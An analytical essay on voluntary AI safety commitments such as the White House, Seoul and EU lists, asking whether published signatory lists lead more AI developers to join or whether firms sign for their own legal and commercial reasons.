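# Whether published signatory lists lead other AI developers to join voluntary safety commitments

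## Voluntary AI safety commitments and their published lists

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise, not required by law, to take stated precautions in developing or using artificial intelligence. The precautions range from testing a new model for dangerous abilities before its release to labelling the pictures and speech it produces. The convener, usually a government but sometimes an industry group, drafts or hosts the text, collects the signatures and publishes the signatories' names. The signatory count is the number of organisations on the list. Since July 2023, the White House and the European Commission (the executive arm of the European Union) have each published two prominent lists, and the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea have jointly published one.

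The people who create a signatory list often want more companies to join it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing the newest American text as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Whether publishing a list leads other companies to join is an open question. It matters in practice because a commitment covers only the companies on the list, so a company that stays out can release a model that the signatories would have held back.

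### What a signature costs

Voluntary commitments vary a good deal in how much they require of signatories, even within one document. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains eight promises, several of which take money and staff. Companies agreed to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to learn how someone might misuse it, with particular attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. They also agreed to guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to obtain the model), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The eighth promise is to build advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, which companies may have had business reasons to do anyway. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies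 only to those more powerful overall than the best model the company already had, so signatories had little to change in the products they were already selling.

Signatories of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 took on fewer tasks, but one could prove far more expensive. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, each promised to publish a safety framework setting out how it will measure the risks of its most advanced models and the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point. For a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, this could mean giving up its main product. Until that happens, signatories only have to write and follow their frameworks.

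Some signatories have not yet even written a safety framework. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the companies that signed in Seoul were expected to share their efforts before a follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025. Ten months after that summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running record by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with a framework. Six signatories still had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. All six remained on the list of signatories. A company can therefore receive whatever credit comes with signing well before it writes a framework, and perhaps without ever writing one.

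The two EU codes work differently because the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on companies whether or not they sign. To sign the code on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), a provider sends a completed form to the Commission. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the signature as a signal of intent to adhere. Because companies must comply with the Act anyway, the added burden of signing is the difference between complying through the code and complying another way. The Commission offsets part of that burden with lighter administration for signatories.

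Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company with none of these would have to spend a considerable amount to set them up. Stan notes that the accord has no timeline and no penalties, so it is unclear how soon the company would have to spend the money.

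### Why these commitments are not law

No legislature enacted any of the five texts, and a company that breaks a commitment faces mainly bad publicity unless a separate law covers the same conduct. The conveners have been open about this. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended to keep them only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Trump told reporters that the 2026 accord was morally binding, while Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

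Of the voluntary commitments, the EU codes are the closest to law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes that code as a "voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported when the first companies joined that signatories still have to meet the Act's obligations.

Critics have dismissed the commitments because they are not binding. Jamie Moles, a manager at the security company ExtraHop, told Infosecurity Magazine that the Seoul text felt like "a classic case of empty promises", mainly because its principles were so vague. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the text but said that regulation would have to accompany it. Their disagreement concerns the value of a long list of signatories and does not explain why companies join it.

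### The main lists

| List | Date | Convener | Opening count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | White House under President Biden | 7 | 16 (July 2024) |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16 | 20 (February 2025) |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | European Commission | 26 | 21, plus xAI for one chapter (September 2026) |
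| EU code on marking AI-generated content | 2026 | European Commission | About 190 (end of July 2026) | 266 (page dated 18 November 2026) |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | White House under President Trump | 6 | 6 (no later signature reported) |

The first White House list reached 16 companies when Apple signed, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The National Archives now keeps that page as historical material, so nobody will add a name to it. For Seoul, the UK government initially announced 16 companies. The change log on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that it added organisations on 7 February 2025 and made no further changes by June 2026. MLex identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brings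 the total to 20.

The table shows a surprising fall in the number of signatories to the general-purpose AI code. Kroet reported 26 companies on 1 August 2025, while the European Commission listed 21 in September 2026. The Commission listed xAI separately because it accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission does not explain the fall on its page and says only that new signatures may take time to appear. Companies may have withdrawn, closed or merged, or officials may have corrected the list. A signatory count therefore cannot be assumed to include every company that ever signed.

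The 2026 accord is the least well documented of the five. Trump published it with a page of signatures on Truth Social, his social network, and it appears to have no official register where later signatories could be added. The count of six signatories is therefore based on that post and on press reports.

### The number, the names and the absences

These lists show how many organisations signed and which ones. Readers with some outside knowledge can also tell which ones did not sign.

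The number of signatories is easy to misread. The code on marking AI-generated content has 266 signatories and the 2026 accord has six, but those six include several of the companies that build the world's most capable models. Eligibility explains much of the gap. On the European Commission's (2026) list for the marking code, 103 organisations signed the section for providers of AI systems and related tools, and 219 signed the section for organisations that use such systems, so 56 signed both. The Commission says about half of the signatories are small and recent companies. The list also includes the fashion house Bulgari, the Barcelona Provincial Council and the National Bank of Romania. It counts seven McCann offices and seven Universal Media offices, in cities such as Zagreb and Skopje, as separate signatories, so two decisions could add 14 to the total.

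The names on a list show better than the total whether a commitment has reached the companies it was written for. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by an American privacy group, lists the first seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since signed all four of the later texts. A company deciding whether to join probably cares more about whether its closest rival has signed than about the total, though this is an inference about competition that nobody has measured on these lists. The names also show how signatories are spread across countries. When the Seoul list grew from 16 to 20 companies, the number of Chinese companies rose from one to three.

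*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but almost entirely ignored what the plans contained and whether the companies followed them. If this one observer's impression is accurate, a company gains most of the available reputational benefit just by appearing on the list.

Absences from the lists take more work to find, but they can be the most revealing. Meta signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the marking code and the 2026 accord, but it declined the general-purpose AI code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta evidently has no general objection to signing commitments, so its reason probably concerns that particular code or its position under it. Microsoft signed all four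 earlier texts but not the 2026 accord, although its chief executive attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Amazon is missing from both the accord and the marking code.

None of the five lists names the companies that refused to sign, so a reader cannot tell from them whether a missing company refused, was never asked, or is still deciding. A company's absence is evidence only if the reader knows that it was eligible to sign and had the opportunity, and that information is not public for most companies outside the frontier group.

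### Three views of why companies join

One view is that a growing list of signatories leads other developers to join. This is a bandwagon effect, in which a firm becomes more likely to join because others have joined. Economists call the measured influence of other firms' decisions on one firm's decision a peer effect, and a bandwagon effect is a positive peer effect.

A competing explanation is that firms join for reasons unrelated to the list. A firm may want a benefit of its own, such as easier dealings with a regulator. Several firms may also join at about the same time because they face the same pressure, such as a new law, and not because they are copying one another.

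Another view is that a longer list weakens the reason to join. Once enough companies have accepted limits, the public worries less and a damaging accident becomes less likely. A company outside the list can then free ride, enjoying both benefits without accepting limits itself.

A signatory list can grow for reasons other than the influence of earlier signatories. The four companies that joined the Seoul list may have done so because they felt they belonged with the 16 already on it. But they also joined just before the Paris summit, when officials had reason to seek new signatures and companies had reason to want good publicity. The cause is even harder to identify for the marking code. Its count rose from about 190 to 266 after the end of July 2026, and the AI Act's marking duties took effect on 2 August. Either a bandwagon effect or the legal deadline could explain that rise. The rise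 is also compatible with free riding, since some companies may hold back because many others have signed, even while the list grows.

A published list can influence only companies that sign after its publication. The Commission announced that it would publish the first signatories of the general-purpose AI code on 1 August 2025, so the official list cannot have influenced the companies in that first group, though they may well have known from the press or from one another who else was signing. By the same reasoning, the published list can account for at most nine of the 16 signatures on the White House commitments of 2023 and at most four of the 20 on the Seoul list.

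No study found so far has isolated the effect of a published signatory count on an AI developer's decision to sign. To do so, a researcher would need to know what the same company would have done had it seen a shorter list, or compare similar companies that saw different counts. Conveners publish the same list to everyone at once, so companies cannot be compared this way. Comparing one month with the next does not isolate the effect either, because laws, summits and scandals in between could also affect companies' decisions.

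## The case that a growing list draws other developers in

A company deciding whether to sign a voluntary AI commitment cannot be sure of the consequences. Customers and officials may reward the signature or ignore it, a lawyer may later cite the commitment against the company, and the extra testing may delay its products by a week or by months. Its rivals face the same uncertainty, and a published list shows which of them signed anyway. The argument for a bandwagon effect is that other companies learn from their rivals' choices, worry about being conspicuously absent, and come to see signing as part of what a responsible developer does.

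### Learning from other companies' choices

When a well-informed company signs, that is evidence that a company can sign without serious harm to its business. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, praised the first seven White House signatories in its statement *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* for showing that companies can accept more oversight "while remaining competitive". If lawyers at Google and Microsoft found nothing ruinous in the text, a smaller developer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have much to worry about.

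The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that such learning can lead to an information cascade, in which people copy those who chose before them regardless of their own information.

Suppose signing is equally likely to be right or wrong, where "right" means that a company will be glad it signed. Each company carries out a private review that reaches the correct answer 70% of the time. The companies decide one after another, seeing the earlier decisions but not the reviews behind them. The first company has only its own review, so it signs if that review is favourable. The second company can infer from that signature that the first review was favourable. It signs if its own review is also favourable. If not, the two reviews cancel out, and in this model it tosses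 a coin to decide.

A third company sees two signatures, but its own review advises against signing. If signing is right, the chance of two signatures in a row is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.595. If signing is wrong, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.195. Multiplying each figure by the chance of an unfavourable review, which is 30% if signing is right and 70% if it is wrong, gives 0.1785 and 0.1365. The third company therefore puts the chance that signing is right at 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, and signs despite its own review.

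The third company would have signed whatever its own review found, so the fourth company learns nothing from its signature. The fourth company is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every company after it. They all sign because of the first two signatures, and none of them is acting foolishly in doing so.

By the same arithmetic, a list of 16 names that grew in this way contains no more information than a list of two. With these numbers, when signing is a mistake, the companies still settle into signing about a quarter of the time. A little public news can stop the process. If the third company also saw a 70% reliable report that signing was a mistake, its estimate that signing was right would fall from 57% to 36% and it would stay out.

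The White House list, however, began with seven companies together in July 2023, rather than one after another. If all the companies that officials approached had decided separately and all had signed, an outsider could have inferred seven favourable reviews. Even an outsider whose own review was unfavourable should then have put the chance that signing was the right decision at more than 99%. But the seven had not been working in isolation. According to the White House, the President and Vice President brought together the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023 to stress their responsibilities, and the companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity. The more the seven talked to one another and to officials, the less an outsider could learn from each additional signature.

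### The cost of being visibly absent

A company's absence from a list means little while most companies are missing from it, but becomes noticeable once nearly every comparable company has signed. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers are careful about safety and half are careless, and that at first 20% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones have signed. A customer who notices that a company is missing should put the chance that it is careful at about 47%, barely below the 50% they would assume without the list. Once 90% of the careful developers and 30% of the careless ones have signed, the customer should lower that estimate to about one in eight. The missing company's reputation has suffered because other companies signed, even though it has done nothing differently.

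The penalty for not signing depends on careful companies being more likely to sign than careless ones. If 90% of both groups had signed, customers could not infer anything from a company's absence. AI commitments may not separate the two groups well. Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) reported that experts doubted the pledges because they lack enforcement, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in how far signatories had kept their promises. A customer who shares these doubts has little reason to penalize a company for not signing.

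Nobody has measured what an AI developer loses in sales, staff or goodwill by staying off a signatory list. Meta refused to sign the EU code on general-purpose AI, and it stayed out even though Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed and the press widely reported its refusal. This suggests that the loss is bearable, at least for a company of Meta's size. A smaller company that sells to cautious business customers may lose more, but that is a guess about how such customers behave.

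### A shared expectation of responsible conduct

A company may also sign without much calculation, because signing has become normal for companies of its kind. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the classic account of this process by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike, even when this does not make them more efficient. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads an uncertain organisation to copy those that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share a training and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

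DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy others most when their goals are ambiguous and they do not understand well which methods achieve them. AI safety in 2023 fitted that description. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) described the evaluation of a model's safety and abilities as "an open area of scientific inquiry". A company with no settled method could save a lot of work by adopting what the leading laboratories had accepted.

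The commitments also helped create settings in which a common expectation forms. In the second White House commitment, signatories promise to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. Wang and colleagues record that six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. Safety staff who meet there can compare practices, and those whose employer does less than others have reason to ask it why.

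The Seoul text of May 2024 is the clearest sign that an expectation was spreading. Its signatories affirmed their commitment to "current best practices", and the practices it lists are the eight White House promises, slightly reworded, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest problems. Seven American companies had made those promises to their own government ten months earlier, and now companies in Abu Dhabi, Beijing and Seoul were affirming them as best practice.

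This supports the bandwagon view only in part, because governments convened the Seoul commitments. Coercive pressure is a common cause that makes organisations alike without any of them copying another, and its effects are hard to distinguish from imitation from outside. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that the promise to guard model weights suits some signatories badly because they largely do not develop models. Companies that make promises of little relevance to their business look very much like the imitators in DiMaggio and Powell's theory, but they would look the same if an official had asked every company to sign a single document.

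### How individual decisions add up

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behavior can depend on a single participant. His main example was a riot, in which each person joins once enough others have done so. For a commitment, the equivalent threshold is the number of other signatories a company needs to see before it will sign.

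Suppose each of ten developers will sign once a certain number of others have signed, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The developer with a threshold of 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the developer with a threshold of 1, two signatures are enough for the next, and so on until all ten have signed.

If the second developer's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first developer still signs. But the second and third developers now both need to see two names and see only one. Everyone else needs more than two, so the list stops at one name.

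The two groups' average thresholds differ only slightly, at 4.5 and 4.6, yet one list is full and the other has failed. An observer who saw only the lists would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first ten companies cared about safety and the second ten did not. Supporters of the bandwagon view can therefore use Granovetter's model to answer the objection that some published lists never grow. A list may stall because one company in the sequence is slightly more reluctant than the others expected.

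Granovetter found the same abruptness in larger groups. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people end up joining when the standard deviation is just over 12. If the thresholds vary slightly more, nearly everyone joins, because enough people have very low thresholds to draw in the rest.

He also allowed for some people having more influence than others. A friend's participation, for example, might count double. Among AI developers, a company's closest rival could have the same influence. If the only signatory on the stalled list is the second developer's main rival, its signature counts as two and the second developer signs. The third then sees two names and joins, and the list grows to ten.

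The model is limited because nobody has measured the joining thresholds of AI developers. Whether a list has grown or stalled, someone can afterwards choose thresholds that fit the result. The model also gives the order in which companies join but cannot explain why one joins after eight weeks and another after a year, and such delays are important in the actual record.

### The growth of the White House list

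Supporters of the bandwagon view can point to two lists of frontier commitments that have grown since publication.

| Date | Companies added | Count afterwards | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | White House list: 15 | White House meeting and Senate hearing the same day; private Senate forum with technology executives the next day |
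| 26 July 2024 | Apple | White House list: 16 | White House progress report on its executive order on AI |
| 7 February 2025 | Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI | Seoul list: 20 | Paris summit three days later |

With its first addition, the White House list more than doubled in under eight weeks, and Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) cited the new signatures as evidence of "growing industry momentum". But the additions came in batches, on dates that suited the conveners. One company's decision in August may have persuaded another to follow, as the threshold model would suggest, but both would appear on the list on the same day in September, so the listing dates can't show whether that happened.

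The companies that joined in September were also of a different kind. According to a Center for a New American Security commentary, CNAS (2023), the first seven already included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. Few frontier developers therefore remained to join. Saenz, in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*, quoted a senior official's explanation that the July companies trained large AI systems, while the September group covered a broader part of the industry, including companies that sell to other businesses or do creative work. The growth from seven to 15 mostly shows that companies outside the frontier were willing to join, and is weak evidence of whether a reluctant frontier developer will follow its rivals. xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023, was the obvious test case,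 and it never appeared on the White House list.

#### A different text in September

The eight newcomers signed a slightly different document from the first seven. In the July text, model-specific promises covered only models more powerful overall than any the industry had released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The comparison with each company's own best model first appeared in the second group's text, as Wang and colleagues note.

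On paper, the September text was more demanding than the July text for a company whose models trailed the leaders. The July text would not have covered such a company's new models if they were weaker than GPT-4, while the September text would cover each one that beat the company's previous best.

Other changes made the promises easier to accept. Under the September text of the White House commitments, companies' responsibilities vary with their roles in developing AI. Companies agree to consider dangers such as biological weapons "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information within the limits of privacy law and existing contracts. A company that sells customer-service software could read these additions as excusing it from much of the testing designed for frontier laboratories.

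These changes had opposing effects, and it is unclear which mattered more to the newcomers. Either way, the bandwagon view is hard to establish because the text changed along with the list between July and September. The second group may have joined because the new terms suited them better, rather than because of the seven names already on the list.

#### Recruitment by the White House

The White House recruited the newcomers, so the published list alone does not explain why they joined. The White House said that it had "secured" the second round of commitments, and Gizmodo's *Palantir Joins Ranks of Companies That Claim They Won’t Use AI* reported that it had been trying to get the largest technology companies to sign. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told reporters that the administration was "pulling every lever we have". Palantir supplies intelligence agencies and the military,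 so a request from the White House comes from a major customer, and refusing it may have carried more risk than signing.

Even if officials recruited the companies, there could still have been a bandwagon effect. An official can tell a company that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have already signed, and this may persuade it to sign too. However, no public record shows what officials said to the eight companies, or whether any company turned them down. The number of refusals would help show how persuasive the list was. The first seven names may have been very persuasive if officials approached only eight companies and all agreed, but if they approached 40, most companies saw the same names and declined.

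#### The reasons the newcomers gave

Five of the eight newcomers left a public account of their decision, and all five spoke mainly about themselves, the government or the country.

In *Why AI?*, Rao (2023), Adobe's general counsel, called the commitments a strong foundation and an important step in the collaboration between industry and government. He told Axios that Adobe had worked on AI responsibility for four years and needed "that momentum from the White House" to push its efforts further. He thus credited the government with the momentum that the reporter saw in the industry. Adobe also used the occasion to urge the other signatories to support a proposed federal law against using AI to impersonate people.

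Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing services to AI developers, came closer to mentioning its peers as a reason. *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the company as "grateful to join fellow industry leaders". Its main argument, though, was that developers must understand a model's weaknesses to improve it, which made signing "not only the right thing to do, but practical". The same post described Scale as the data partner of the leading model developers and said that keeping the commitments would depend on thorough testing. Scale had a testing platform to sell, and its likely customers included companies that had signed in July. It may have joined them for commercial reasons, in which case the earlier signatories would have influenced Scale through trade rather than imitation.

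Gizmodo's *Palantir Among First Tech Firms to Promise White House* quoted Akash Jain, the head of Palantir's US government business, who said that the company had made the commitments "along with other leading AI companies". He gave open competition and American leadership in technology as the reasons for wanting effective governance. Nvidia named all seven July signatories in its announcement, but only to explain where the commitments came from, and gave more space to its chief scientist's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that day. In a later report on its progress on the commitments, Salesforce presented its decision to sign as an extension of its long-standing concern with trust. It mentioned the "seven other enterprise AI companies" that signed on the same day, but not the July group.

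Several newcomers mentioned other signatories, but none gave the others' signatures as its reason for joining. This is only weak evidence against the view that companies sign because others have. A company that signed because its rivals had would gain nothing by announcing it, and press statements tend to present every decision as a matter of principle. The friendly references to fellow leaders are equally weak evidence of influence. No statement of reasons from Cohere, IBM or Stability AI has been found.

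### Apple's signature

Apple's case best fits the idea that a company is worse off for being absent from the list. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed in July 2023, so Apple was the only one of the five largest American technology companies that had not. When it signed a year later, the White House said the signature was "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", The Washington Times (2024) reported. The administration was in effect using Apple's signature to strengthen the expectation on other developers.

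The timing of Apple's decision fits this explanation poorly. Apple's four main rivals were on the list from the first day. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, but Apple stayed out for another ten months. Reuters' *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks* counted 15 other signatories when Apple finally joined, the same number as in the previous autumn, so any pressure from the list had not grown in the meantime.

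Apple's business had changed by the time it signed. It announced Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features for its phones and computers, in June 2024, signed the commitments in July and began releasing the features to the public in October. Tech Brew linked the signature to preparations for that release. A company about to put generative AI on hundreds of millions of devices has good reason to reassure customers and regulators, regardless of what its rivals have done.

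A defender of the bandwagon view could accept all of this and still give the list part of the credit. Before June 2024, few people would have expected Apple to make a promise about generative AI, because it sold hardly any. Once Apple had a product to launch, reporters and officials could use the list to compare it with Google and Microsoft, and its absence would have begun to look odd. This account is reasonable, but Apple gave no public reason for signing, and the product launch is enough to explain the date.

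### The growth of the Seoul list

The Seoul list can be seen as the latest step in a sequence. Infosecurity Magazine traced it to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where eight of the later Seoul signatories agreed to give deeper access to their models before release. The UK government advertised the 16 names it announced in May 2024 as an "expanded list of signatories". Nine of the 16 were already on the White House list, including all seven of that list's first signatories. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

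These seven companies could have read the White House list before they signed in Seoul, so it might have influenced them, if influence carries over from one commitment to the next. xAI is the most suggestive example because it stayed off the American list, then signed in Seoul beside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the Seoul commitments also had new conveners, a new text and an international summit to announce them, any of which could have brought in companies that had no connection with the White House. Six of the seven are based outside the United States and may never have been invited to sign the American commitments.

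None of the four companies that joined in February 2025 is known to have said publicly why it joined. MLex reported no explanation from any of them, and the British technology ministry did not respond to MLex's questions.

The bandwagon view fits some of these companies better than others. Nvidia had already accepted most of the listed best practices when it signed the White House commitments in 2023. Yet it stayed off the Seoul list for more than eight months while many of its largest customers were on it. MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese developers of large language models, like Zhipu AI, which was on the original list. If Chinese developers look mainly to one another, Zhipu's signature may have mattered more to them than the other 15. This would be an example of Granovetter's weighting, with one close rival counting for more than a group of distant ones.

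But Zhipu's name had been public since May 2024, and both companies joined on the same day, in the week before the Paris summit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a much higher profile, did not join, although its model had just shaken investors' confidence in Nvidia. The UK government added no one in the 16 months after the summit, although a list that draws companies in should attract them somewhat more easily at 20 names than at 16.

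## The case that firms join for reasons of their own

The Seoul list may have stopped growing because the companies still outside it had nothing to gain from signing, however many others had signed. On this view, the signatory count is only the result of companies' separate decisions. Each company considers what legal advantage signing would bring, how hard the convener is pressing, whether customers want it to sign, and how much of the promised work it already does.

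Separate decisions of this kind can still produce a list that grows steadily. Suppose ten developers each compare the legal work that signing would save with the cost of the new measures, and seven find that the savings are larger. They sign at different times because one gets its lawyers' opinion within a week, another waits for a board meeting, and a third waits until it launches a product. All seven would have signed on the same days if the convener had kept the list secret, but an outsider who saw the list grow from one name to three and then seven could easily mistake this for a bandwagon effect.

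The EU code on general-purpose AI is a good case for examining this view because the European Commission has explained what companies gain by signing, and several prominent companies have said why they signed or refused.

### What signing brings under the AI Act

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also test them for weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, set out ways to meet these duties.

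Signing changes how a company shows that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that refuses to sign may therefore still have to get its lawyers to work through the code.

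A signature may also reduce a fine under the AI Act. The Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, describes adherence to a code as a possible mitigating factor. The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion.

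These advantages are limited, because following the code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not prove it. Signatories also still have to answer questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents. The burden of signing is limited too. The Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out every measure, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time.

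The Commission offered the same stated benefits to the first company that signed as to the twenty-sixth. A company that cared only about these benefits would therefore have had no reason to check who else had signed.

### The first 26 signatories

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August. Their public statements suggest that they spent those three weeks on legal review. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported on 11 July that Meta, Google and OpenAI wanted to study the text before deciding. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would probably sign but needed to read the documents, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

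Google decided to sign the EU's AI code two days before the deadline. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quotes Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, who still feared that the AI Act and the code would slow the development of AI in Europe. A company might sign a text it dislikes if the legal benefit outweighs its objections. But OpenAI had already said it would sign, so Google may also have worried about standing apart from a close rival.

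Pressure from the convener is easier to see. The Commission, which asked the companies to sign, would soon supervise them and could later fine them. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" seems too strong, since Meta openly refused, but a company may well hesitate to turn down its future supervisor.

There is less evidence that customers demanded signatures. A signature might reassure a European bank that builds a service on another company's model, but European businesses also buy from developers that have not signed. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to a DeepSeek model. Savings on that scale probably matter more to most buyers than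 a signature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to require independent audits when they buy AI systems. This proposal concerns audits rather than signatures, but it would be less necessary if buyers already insisted on proof of safety.

Signing the code also added more work for some companies than for others. The European Commission says that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so smaller signatories such as the French software company Linagora could concentrate on documentation and copyright. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did have to think about the safety chapter, but they had already promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks. For both groups, the code may have required less new work than its length suggests.

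### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also warned that it would hold back advanced AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it.

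Kaplan's complaint about scope fits the view that companies decide for their own reasons whether to join. If the code requires more than the Act, a company can save money by complying with the Act alone, even after paying for the extra paperwork. Meta could also wait, because the European Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026 and gave models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

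Kaplan did refer to other companies, but they were ones that had criticised the European rules, and he said Meta shared their concerns about overreach. Any peer influence may therefore have strengthened Meta's decision to refuse. A signatory list cannot show this kind of influence because it names only the companies that joined.

Meta was still not on the signatory list in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, although its main American rivals had been on the list for more than a year.

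### xAI's single chapter

xAI signed the chapter on safety and security and left out the other two. In a statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an overreach.

A company that opts out of a chapter cannot rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the duties that chapter covers, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. xAI had not changed its position by September 2026.

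Of the three chapters, xAI signed only the one closest to its Seoul promises. It rejected the copyright rules, which could affect how it gathers training data. If xAI had only wanted to match its rivals, it would probably have signed all three, as they did. But it announced its choice after Google had said it would sign, so its rivals' decisions may have persuaded it to sign something, while the chapters' content determined which one.

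### The absence of the large Chinese developers

TechInformed noted that the first list included no companies based in China. In September 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI were still not on the list. MiniMax and Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, so they had no general objection to commitments organized by foreign governments.

The Act can apply to these companies even though many release their model weights for anyone to download. Arab 48 explains that an open licence removes some documentation duties under certain conditions, but not for models with systemic risk. In late August 2026, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission did not name them, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

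None of the five companies appears to have explained its absence. The Huxiu commentary is about the marking code, which these developers also did not sign, and it suggests that they face pressure from two governments. Signing could conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced model weights abroad, while staying out could raise their compliance costs in Europe and leave them with less say over the rules. These are a commentator's guesses about their motives, but they could also apply to the general-purpose code, since it deals more directly with the models themselves.

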